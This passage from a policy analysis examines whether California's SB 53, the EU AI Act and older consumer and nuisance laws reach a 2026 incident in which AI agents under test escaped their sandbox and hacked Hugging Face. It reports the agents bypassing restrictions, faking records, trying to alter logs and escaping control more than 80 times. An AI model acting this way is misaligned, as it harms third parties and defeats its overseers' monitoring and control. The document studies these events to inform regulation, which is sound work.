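| 10 August | Cal OES tells legislators that the event was not reportable |
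| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports |

A reporting duty does little good if the staff who would file the report don't know what has happened. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May, so they let the tests resume. OpenAI had software that monitors models' reasoning for signs of trouble but did not run it on these tests. It later found that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

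This also makes the legal deadline hard to apply. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident but does not specify whose knowledge counts. If the 15 days started on 20 July, any report was due on 4 August. If they started with the first sighting in May, the deadline would have passed before the attack on Hugging Face began, although the events of May may not have been reportable by themselves.

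### Does the definition fit?

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. Two cover unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, but only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The intrusion injured nobody and caused limited financial damage, so none of the three applies.

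The harm requirement excludes some alarming events. A foreign government could steal the weights of a frontier model, and the developer would not have to tell Cal OES unless somebody was hurt. The act's chapter on whistleblowers uses a broader definition, which also counts theft that causes property damage or loss.

The remaining category, which requires no harm, covers a frontier model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written soon after the incident, found at least some uncertainty in each of these conditions.

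Deception is difficult to establish, especially if it depends on what a model intended. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to finish its test with stolen information, which may count as deceiving the company. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Greenblatt (2026) later reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents had faked some records and tried to alter logs, but "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans."

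Both sides can use that finding. The act refers to deceptive techniques and does not mention motives, so falsifying a record to fool an automatic grader could count. A company could reply that the grader only scores answers and is not one of its "controls or monitoring". That reply is harder to make about logs, because security staff depend on them. The argument that there was deception was therefore stronger by the end of August than when Arnold and Llerena wrote.

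The condition about evaluations is easier to satisfy. The law excludes an evaluation only if it was designed to elicit the deceptive behavior in question. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes this exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI wanted to see whether its models could hack assigned targets in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, it had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company or to see whether the models would deceive OpenAI.

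Arnold and Llerena thought that increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities could raise the risk somewhat, and a break-in with limited damage is far less severe than a catastrophe as the act defines it. But the act's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents had done both. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current models' abilities made loss of control possible. It is unclear whether an incident "demonstrates" increased risk if it only reveals an existing danger.

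According to a sentence near the end of AGORA's copy of the act, courts are to interpret the act liberally in line with its purposes, which favors reporting. The legislators also wrote that reports should help the government respond when dangerous new abilities emerge. The incident was therefore arguably reportable, though OpenAI would have had a reasonable defense for not reporting it.

Filing would have taken little work. A report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. But giving the reasons is awkward, because to use the fourth category, a company has to state in writing that its model deceived it and showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Cal OES can pass that statement to other state agencies, and SB 53 gives the company no immunity in return. The act allows penalties for failing to report, but when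 the definition is this uncertain, a cautious lawyer could easily advise waiting.

A developer may also wait in good faith because it does not yet know whether the incident must be reported. The public evidence that agents had tampered with records came out 22 days after the deadline counted from 20 July. Arnold and Llerena object that governments want incident reports partly to find out whether a model was deceptive or dangerous, but a developer has no duty to report until it has determined this itself. SB 53 allows developers to amend a report when they learn more, but that helps only if they have already filed one. New York and Illinois use the same definition with a 72-hour deadline, which leaves even less time to investigate.

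### The state's answer

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The detailed reports came out 16 days later, so Cal OES could have considered the evidence of log tampering only if OpenAI had shared it privately.

Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the act, and a narrow duty has a practical advantage, because if developers had to report every failed safeguard, officials might miss the serious cases among the trivial ones. But someone could think this incident should be reportable without thinking that every incident should be. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law requiring so little information can cover more events, and that narrow definitions can be reserved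 for duties that burden companies more.

Snow's answer does not bind a court, and Cal OES has no power to define a critical safety incident by regulation. But the answer is the closest thing to an official interpretation, and lawyers for the next developer in OpenAI's position will probably rely on it. In this case, a regulator's narrow reading may influence the reporting standard more than any company's argument, because developers can take it to mean that they don't have to report even an attack on another company.

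Legislators were unhappy with the result. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. By September he was saying that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident if Newsom had not vetoed it in 2024. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", and OpenAI had by then called for stronger safeguards in the act, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

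The public learned about this incident because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it, and OpenAI then chose to explain its part. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed cases in which their models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover any of these incidents either. Because these incidents came to light through voluntary statements and journalism, there is no good way to estimate how many others remain unknown.

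In California, members of the public can also report incidents through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, and Hugging Face could have done so as the victim. However, Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. An outsider would also struggle to explain how a model had deceived its developer. When Hugging Face announced the attack, even OpenAI had not worked out that its models were responsible.

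European rules seem more likely to require a report of such an event. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, even if they never release the model. Under the Code, a developer would not have to prove deception first.

### Reports on models used inside the company

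Developers must send Cal OES summaries of internal-use risk every three months or on a schedule they set. These summaries could have given the state an earlier warning. The duty may be valuable because the main model in the July incident was never meant for release, and companies often use internal models with fewer safeguards than the ones they sell.

The duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that has done no assessments has nothing to summarize. Arnold and Llerena warn that linking reports to assessments without setting minimum requirements for those assessments gives companies a reason to do fewer or weaker ones. A developer's binding framework limits this problem only a little, because the developer decides how much internal assessment the framework promises.

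The summaries that companies send to Cal OES can also be out of date. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February, through more training and access to more tools. By March its abilities may be very different, although no single change seemed important enough to trigger an update. The next summary may describe the model as it is now or repeat an assessment that is months old. Cal OES would have trouble telling which, because the act requires summaries without the underlying data and provides no independent way to check them.

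It is also unclear which developers must report incidents. New York will require large developers to register, but California has no equivalent. LawAI's January 2026 analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, identified only two publicly known frontier developers, xAI and OpenAI, and considered only OpenAI a large one. Anthropic had already published a framework to comply with the act, so the list was probably incomplete.

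The public can't find out how many summaries of internal use Cal OES has received. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law and requires Cal OES to give access only to staff who need them. The act allows officials to send incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it doesn't say whether they can send the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because these documents may be the best source of information about threats to national security.

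The first official incident figures are due on 1 January 2027, when Cal OES must begin publishing yearly reports. Those reports must be anonymized and aggregated, and cover only critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed. Because there are so few large developers, Cal OES may have to omit most details to avoid identifying a company. If it reports no incidents, readers will not know whether no serious incident happened, developers failed to recognize one, or the definition excluded one. Ziosi writes that one of California's remaining tasks is to get enough information about serious incidents to the government.

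### Which employees can speak up

Employees can reveal what a company fails to report, and SB 53 protects them in two ways. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, including SB 53, can report it to a government agency under California's general whistleblower law. Covered employees, who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law.

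Nobody yet knows how large that group is. LawAI suggests it might include everyone who works on information security, or only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. Neither protection covers contractors, although developers often use them to look for flaws in their models. Employees of outside testing organizations also get no protection when they report on a developer.

San Francisco Public Press traced these limits to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, a few weeks before Newsom signed the bill. Earlier drafts had covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, and an expert panel that Newsom convened had recommended protecting contractors and other third parties. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies worried about trade secrets and about employees using the protections unfairly. California State Assembly staff wrote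 that legislators had narrowed the bill in several ways "to address opposition concerns", including dropping a requirement for independent audits.

The act protects covered employees who report a foreseeable danger before anyone is hurt, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific, substantial and potentially catastrophic. The Public Press therefore overstates the gap when it reports that employees mostly lack protection until harm has occurred. But the standard is still hard to meet for an employee who has seen something strange and cannot calculate how many people it might kill.

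Suppose an OpenAI engineer had wanted to tell the state in May that agents were getting online without permission. If the engineer was a covered employee, the law would have protected the report only if the engineer could reasonably see a catastrophic danger in what the agents were doing. Any other employee would have needed reasonable cause to suspect a violation, perhaps of OpenAI's framework. A contractor who saw the same activity would have had neither protection. Cal OES's answer in August probably made reporting harder, because a company can now cite it against an employee who claims that a similar incident was reportable.

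Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The employee receives monthly updates, and officers and directors see the disclosures and responses at least once a quarter. That could help with the kind of failure OpenAI described, in which information did not reach the people who needed it. But on a quarterly schedule, directors might not have heard about a concern raised in late May until after the July attack.

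LawAI points out that a company that retaliates against an employee for reporting faces a state fine of at most $10,000. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat. A court can stop the retaliation quickly and award legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

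New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules of its own, but the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. A contractor working on the same model could therefore have better protection in New York than in California.

Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that employees are an important source of information but reveal only a minority of cases. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Of the cases that the companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed about 17%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Most of the employees who were publicly named said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties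 changed.

Financial rewards made a considerable difference. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can receive a share of what the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. Even a 30% share of its maximum penalty would be $300,000 per violation, which may be less than an employee at a leading AI company stands to lose in stock.

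The fraud study includes only frauds that somebody eventually exposed, so the share of all fraud that employees expose could be quite different. AI staff may be more willing to speak up if they believe many lives are at stake. But they may find it harder to know when to do so, because a false accounting entry is easier to recognize than a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

### Reporting in aviation and in ordinary workplaces

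Pilots have long had a similar problem, since they could lose their license for reporting a mistake. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting program in 1975. It soon concluded that people would report more freely to an agency that could not punish them, so in 1976 it asked NASA to run what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report to NASA, whose staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn.

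The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except when the reports involve accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it normally waives the penalty if the person reported the violation within ten days, did not commit it intentionally, and had no other violation in the previous five years.

The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA warns that nobody can use them to calculate how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary and some people are more likely to file than others. But a single report can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone, and SB 53 tends to leave out such events. The volume of reports also suggests that confidentiality and immunity overcome some of the reluctance to report, though it does not show how many events still go unreported.

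American workplace injury records provide better evidence of how much a mandatory system can miss. Many employers must log work injuries that need more than first aid. In a 2006 article, Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues compared Michigan's results from the official survey based on these logs with workers' compensation claims and other state records. They reported that the survey had missed 61% of work-related injuries and illnesses, or as many as 68% after they estimated the cases missing from every source. Some of the undercount was due to the survey's design rather than to employers.

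The first-aid threshold gave employers and workers a reason to limit treatment. More than a third of the occupational health practitioners surveyed for a 2009 Government Accountability Office report said that employers or workers had pressed them to undertreat an injury to keep it out of the log. A company can influence whether an event is reportable by changing how it responds to the event. An AI developer might do something similar, without intending to deceive, by closing an investigation before it finds out whether a model was hiding its actions.

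Companies may fail to report incidents even when a rule defines them clearly and sets a short deadline. Since 2015, employers have had to tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within 24 hours when a worker loses a limb or an eye or is hospitalized for a work injury. OSHA received 10,388 reports in the first year but estimated that employers had failed to report perhaps half or more of such injuries. It thought many employers did not know about the rule and others saw little risk in ignoring it. Frontier developers have many lawyers, so a low chance of discovery is a more likely reason for them not to report than ignorance of the rule.

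| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Workplace injury reporting | SB 53 incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individual aviation workers | Employers | Developers; the public may also report |
| Who receives the report | NASA, which cannot punish the reporter | OSHA, which can fine the employer, for the most severe injuries | Cal OES, which may pass it to other agencies |
| Protection for the reporter | Confidentiality and limited immunity | No immunity for the employer | Confidentiality but no immunity |
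| What triggers a report | Any safety concern | Mostly injuries that have already happened | Harm, or deception that shows increased catastrophic risk |

The comparison with aviation is imperfect because SB 53 regulates a few large companies, while the aviation system protects thousands of individuals. A company with immunity might use it to avoid responsibility for poor safeguards, whereas a pilot usually has personal reasons to avoid another mistake. Aviation also has separate, mandatory investigations for serious accidents, so it does not rely on voluntary reports alone.

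Researchers could measure unreported workplace injuries because injured workers often leave other records, such as compensation claims and hospital bills. Frontier AI incidents leave few comparable records. Hugging Face had its own evidence because the agents attacked its servers, but a model that evades its developer's controls while staying inside the company's network may leave traces only in the developer's logs.

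## How have regulators used their discretion so far?

In August 2026 Cal OES concluded that OpenAI did not have to report its models' attack on Hugging Face. Three months later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the same attack under much older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Other American officials have also used general laws, while the European Commission has used the AI Act.

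| Authority | What it has done in 2026 | Law it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's AI Office | Demanded information from developers; reportedly plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | AI Act |
| California Attorney General | Subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it in November | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
| Fifteen other state attorneys general | Sent OpenAI a warning letter in August | Consumer protection and data privacy |
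| Federal Trade Commission | Subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October | Consumer protection |
| Cal OES | Found that OpenAI had no duty to report the July attack | SB 53 |

### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to compel cooperation that it previously had to request. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers meant to be used in escalating order. The office can first demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model, using outside experts and access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. A provider can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case, much as it does under competition law.

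Article 101 of the Act caps fines for withholding information at 3% of turnover, the same as for other breaches, so a provider gains little by hiding a violation. Christoph instead gives a maximum of 1% for withholding information.

The office may struggle to use these powers often. In May, Christoph described the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. The office can consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which held its first meeting this summer, according to the European Commission. The panel can alert the office to a systemic risk, but the office's own staff have to build the case.

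The Commission has promised to place more trust in companies that sign the Code of Practice, and to ask the others for more information and more detail. Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed but have faced the most pressure so far, so signing does not protect a company from pressure after a public incident. It is hard to tell whether signing brings lighter treatment at other times, because the office does not publish its correspondence with providers.

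Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said on 9 October that the first formal requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient.

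One question was whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. It is a little surprising that the office still had to ask this after a year of compliance dialogues. The office may have known the answer and wanted it in a form that exposes the company to a fine if the answer is misleading. Or the dialogues may have dealt more with models for sale than with what happens inside the laboratory.

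On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, to open in December or possibly January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

An investigation could take years. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened its first formal case under that law, against X, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later. At the same pace, a fine for the July attack would come around the end of 2028, when the models involved will be long out of date. Christoph argues that the early platform cases mattered anyway, because companies took compliance more seriously once they saw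 the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

### Does the AI Act reach internal tests?

The investigations may fail because the AI Act may not cover the incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion applies because the agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts were already questioning in September how far the Commission's powers reach.

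Bloomberg's sources outlined the opposing argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this some support, because it requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt.

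The two articles are easier to reconcile for some models than for others. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models behind the July attack. If the preview placed Sol on the European market, OpenAI's later testing was not "prior to" that point, and the exemption would not cover it. But OpenAI says it never intended to release the research model also involved in the attack. The case for the exemption is strongest for that model, even though an unreleased model with its filters off may be the more dangerous of the two.

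The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. The agents reached the real world, but their accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

The Code of Practice covers models that companies use only internally, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities that legislators excluded. The Commission must also link any violation to a risk at the European level, which may be why it asked both companies whether the breaches affected organizations in the EU.

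On balance, the Commission has a good argument for models already on the market and a much weaker one for models that are never released. If it loses on unreleased models, companies will have a reason to classify more of their work as research.

### Letters, subpoenas and a lawsuit

The first organized American response came from states that have no frontier AI law. On 3 August the attorneys general of Iowa, Texas, Florida, Pennsylvania and eleven other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They warned that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and told the company to preserve eleven categories of documents and not to punish employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct.

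The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced cyberattacks until it could show that the tests could be run safely. This request conflicts with the approach of the newer laws, which depend on developers finding out what their models can do. A company that stopped such testing altogether would struggle to meet its duty under the EU's Code to assess cyber offense. They had no court order, so OpenAI could decline.

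The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the investigation to the summer. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The request for marketing materials suggests a legal theory based on deception, because the agency can act against a company whose safety claims mislead consumers. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it usually obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company later violates it.

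California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had some influence over OpenAI's safety practices through charity law, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025, OpenAI needed his office not to oppose a restructuring of its business. In the resulting agreement, OpenAI promised that the nonprofit's safety committee would keep its authority over the company, including the power to halt a model's release.

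After the July attack, California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation, and he subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. He added in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that his office was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI surrender any profits from the practices, according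 to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

OpenAI replied that Bonta appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI has a point that the problem is wider, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed that their models got into other organizations' systems. But Bonta also used his discretion in choosing a defendant, and he chose the company with the best-documented and probably the most serious incident.

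### Why officials reach for older laws

Bonta brought the suit under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. The complaint's title page does not list SB 53, and no official is known to have sought a penalty under SB 53 since its duties began in January. Bonta could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful" business practice, which lets the state base a claim on violations of other laws.

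The attorney general had several practical reasons to pass over SB 53, even though the new law was written for these companies. SB 53 provides only a civil penalty when a developer breaches its safety duties. Under the older laws, a judge can order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which is worth far more to the public than a $1 million penalty.

The older laws also let Bonta avoid SB 53's definitions. He does not have to prove that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", a point on which Cal OES's answer would have helped the defense. He also does not have to show that OpenAI broke a promise in the particular document it designated under SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he needs to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, and OpenAI cannot use the good-faith defense that SB 53 sometimes allows.

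The older law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, so it takes 400 violations to reach SB 53's maximum for a single one. But a judge may count every person who saw a misleading statement as a separate violation, so the total for a company with hundreds of millions of users could be much larger.

Judges also have decades of experience with unfair-competition cases, but nobody knows how they would interpret "materially false" or "catastrophic risk" in SB 53. An attorney general who loses the first case could leave the whole industry with a narrow reading of the law. Most states have no frontier AI law, so their attorneys general can only use existing laws. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general urged Congress not to override state AI laws and argued that states must be free both to use existing laws and to write new ones, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta,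 Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

The European Commission similarly opened an investigation of X's chatbot Grok under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, before the AI Office had its enforcement powers, after sexualized fake images spread on the platform. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* cites the investigation as an example of the Commission using other digital laws to examine generative AI.

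Older laws also have weaknesses. Public nuisance suits over industrial products, for example, can be slow and uncertain. Santa Clara County sued paint makers over lead in 2000, other California cities and counties joined, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids in 2021.

Relying on these laws also leaves the new law's requirements unclear. If Bonta wins on nuisance, other developers will learn that they must contain their agents, but not how specific a safety framework must be or when a changed interpretation counts as a modification. Companies will keep deciding those questions themselves. The deception claims may even give developers more reason to promise less.

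### What a fine is worth

Economists often model deterrence using the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the probability that an authority detects and punishes a violation. A company that cared only about money would break a rule whenever the gain exceeded the expected penalty.

Anthropic reported $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, $1 million, equals just under eight minutes of revenue. A fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion, which is eleven days of revenue and roughly 2,000 times California's maximum.

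| Chance of detection and punishment | Expected penalty, one SB 53 violation | Expected penalty, EU maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $102 million |
| 25% | $250,000 | $510 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $2.04 billion |

Suppose skipping a promised test lets a company release a model one day earlier, and the extra day is worth 1% of a day's revenue, or $1.85 million. SB 53's fine would not deter a company that considered only money, even if punishment were certain. The maximum European fine would deter it as long as the chance of punishment was above about one in a thousand.

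The European figures overstate the likely fine. The Act counts turnover in the preceding financial year, and Anthropic has grown fast, with revenue of only $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum. The probability that a violation will be punished is unknown in both Europe and California, because nobody knows how many violations have occurred. The absence of penalties under SB 53 could mean that punishment is unlikely or that developers have mostly complied.

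The formula also leaves out several things that could make the Californian law more effective than it looks. A company could commit many violations at once, for instance by skipping a test for each of several models, and SB 53 has no rule for counting them. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents and its executives to testify under oath. Damage to a company's reputation could cost it more than the fine, particularly for Anthropic while it prepares to sell shares to the public. In Europe, the power to withdraw a model from the market is probably a greater threat than any fine, because losing a market of 450 million people could cost more than eleven days of revenue.

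Many people at these companies also want to prevent a catastrophe, regardless of the fine. The calculation is most useful where that motive is weak, such as when filing a tedious report or running a test that staff consider pointless. California's fine gives a company little financial reason to do either.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

None of the frontier AI laws has been through a full cycle of enactment, enforcement and review. The closest completed case is New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates software that employers use to screen job applicants and employees seeking promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023, with fines of up to $500 for a first violation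 and $1,500 for later ones.

The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. The department's final rules defined this narrowly, covering a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer could therefore decide that a manager's involvement put its software outside the law, without having to tell anyone.

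For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of employers had visibly posted an audit. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a posted audit is breaking the law, has judged its software exempt, or does not use such software, so this figure is not a compliance rate. The researchers called this ambiguity "null compliance". The students may also have missed some documents.

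In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement. The department mostly waited for complaints and received only two about these tools in two years. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. When the auditors reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations.

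The second review is more revealing because both teams looked at the same companies. The auditors found 17 potential violations, while the department found one. A fuller investigation might have cleared some of the 17, but the gap is hard to explain by bad luck. The department lacked technical expertise and had not consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped.

Frontier AI regulators have an easier task in that they oversee perhaps a dozen companies, not thousands of employers, and could read every safety framework in a week. But they have the same problem with complaints. Job applicants usually don't know when a biased program has rejected them, and members of the public are even less likely to know when a developer has skipped a test. The complaints against OpenAI this year came from a specialist watchdog that compared published documents line by line. A missing incident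 report, like an employer's missing audit, could mean either that none was required or that the company failed to comply.

### Cooperation and its limits

A respected theory of regulation supports the AI Office's preference for dialogue. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should usually start with persuasion and, if a company does not respond, escalate to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a license. They thought most companies would cooperate at the bottom of this "pyramid", but only if those companies believed that the regulator could and would escalate.

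Persuasion suits frontier AI because the companies know much more about it than the officials do. An engineer can explain an ambiguous test result in a conversation, whereas a company facing a lawsuit will have its lawyers write the answer. Testing standards are also still changing, and a company that could be fined for an honest mistake may avoid trying a new method.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates how confrontation could discourage disclosure. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes how OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office about more than 80 losses of control, and how Bonta put the figure in the complaint and repeated it at a press conference. The public has good reason to know that number, but other developers' lawyers will notice what happened to the company that disclosed it and may advise telling regulators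 less.

Bonta's account also shows why a regulator might lose patience. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, the state lost little information by confronting OpenAI, because the company was already sharing little.

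Another objection to cooperation is that outsiders cannot check it. The Commission has not published what it asked for in the dialogues or what providers changed as a result. Officials who spend a year discussing a company's methods may come to share its view of what is reasonable, and no competitor, researcher or court would see it happen. Some secrecy is unavoidable when the subject is how to break into a system or build a weapon, but much of the advice about procedures could be public.

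The events of 2026 fit Ayres and Braithwaite's model fairly well so far. European regulators began with dialogue, made formal requests when voluntary documents proved inadequate, and may now be moving to investigations. The randomized studies of workplace inspections are better evidence of whether this pressure changes what developers do than anything yet available on AI.

The Commission's power to accept binding commitments could combine some advantages of both approaches. OpenAI might, for example, promise to run its monitoring software on every test of a model's hacking ability, and the Commission could close the case in return. Unlike advice in a private dialogue, such a promise would be enforceable. If the Commission also published it, other developers could see what the AI Office considers adequate without waiting until 2028 for a fine.

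## Do outside auditors check conduct or paperwork?

If OpenAI promised a regulator that it would monitor every hacking test, somebody would have to check whether it did. Few officials could do this themselves, so much of the work may fall to outside auditors. Their findings will depend on the evidence they can examine.

Suppose a developer has promised to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. An auditor who reads only documents can confirm that the company has a testing policy and has written up a result. An auditor who also sees the test logs could check whether staff ran the whole test, and on which version of the model. With access to the model, the auditor could rerun part of the test and compare the scores. The auditor might also learn from interviews that someone switched to an easier test after a bad result, which the documents may not mention.

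A company that picks its own auditor can avoid the strict ones, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A company that controls publication can keep unwelcome findings from the public. The best evidence on how payment and selection affect audits comes from factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. As formal safeguards, the state certified auditors and could strike off any who filed false reports, and it barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

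*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the required measurements cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

The sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which made four changes together:

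- **Selection.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
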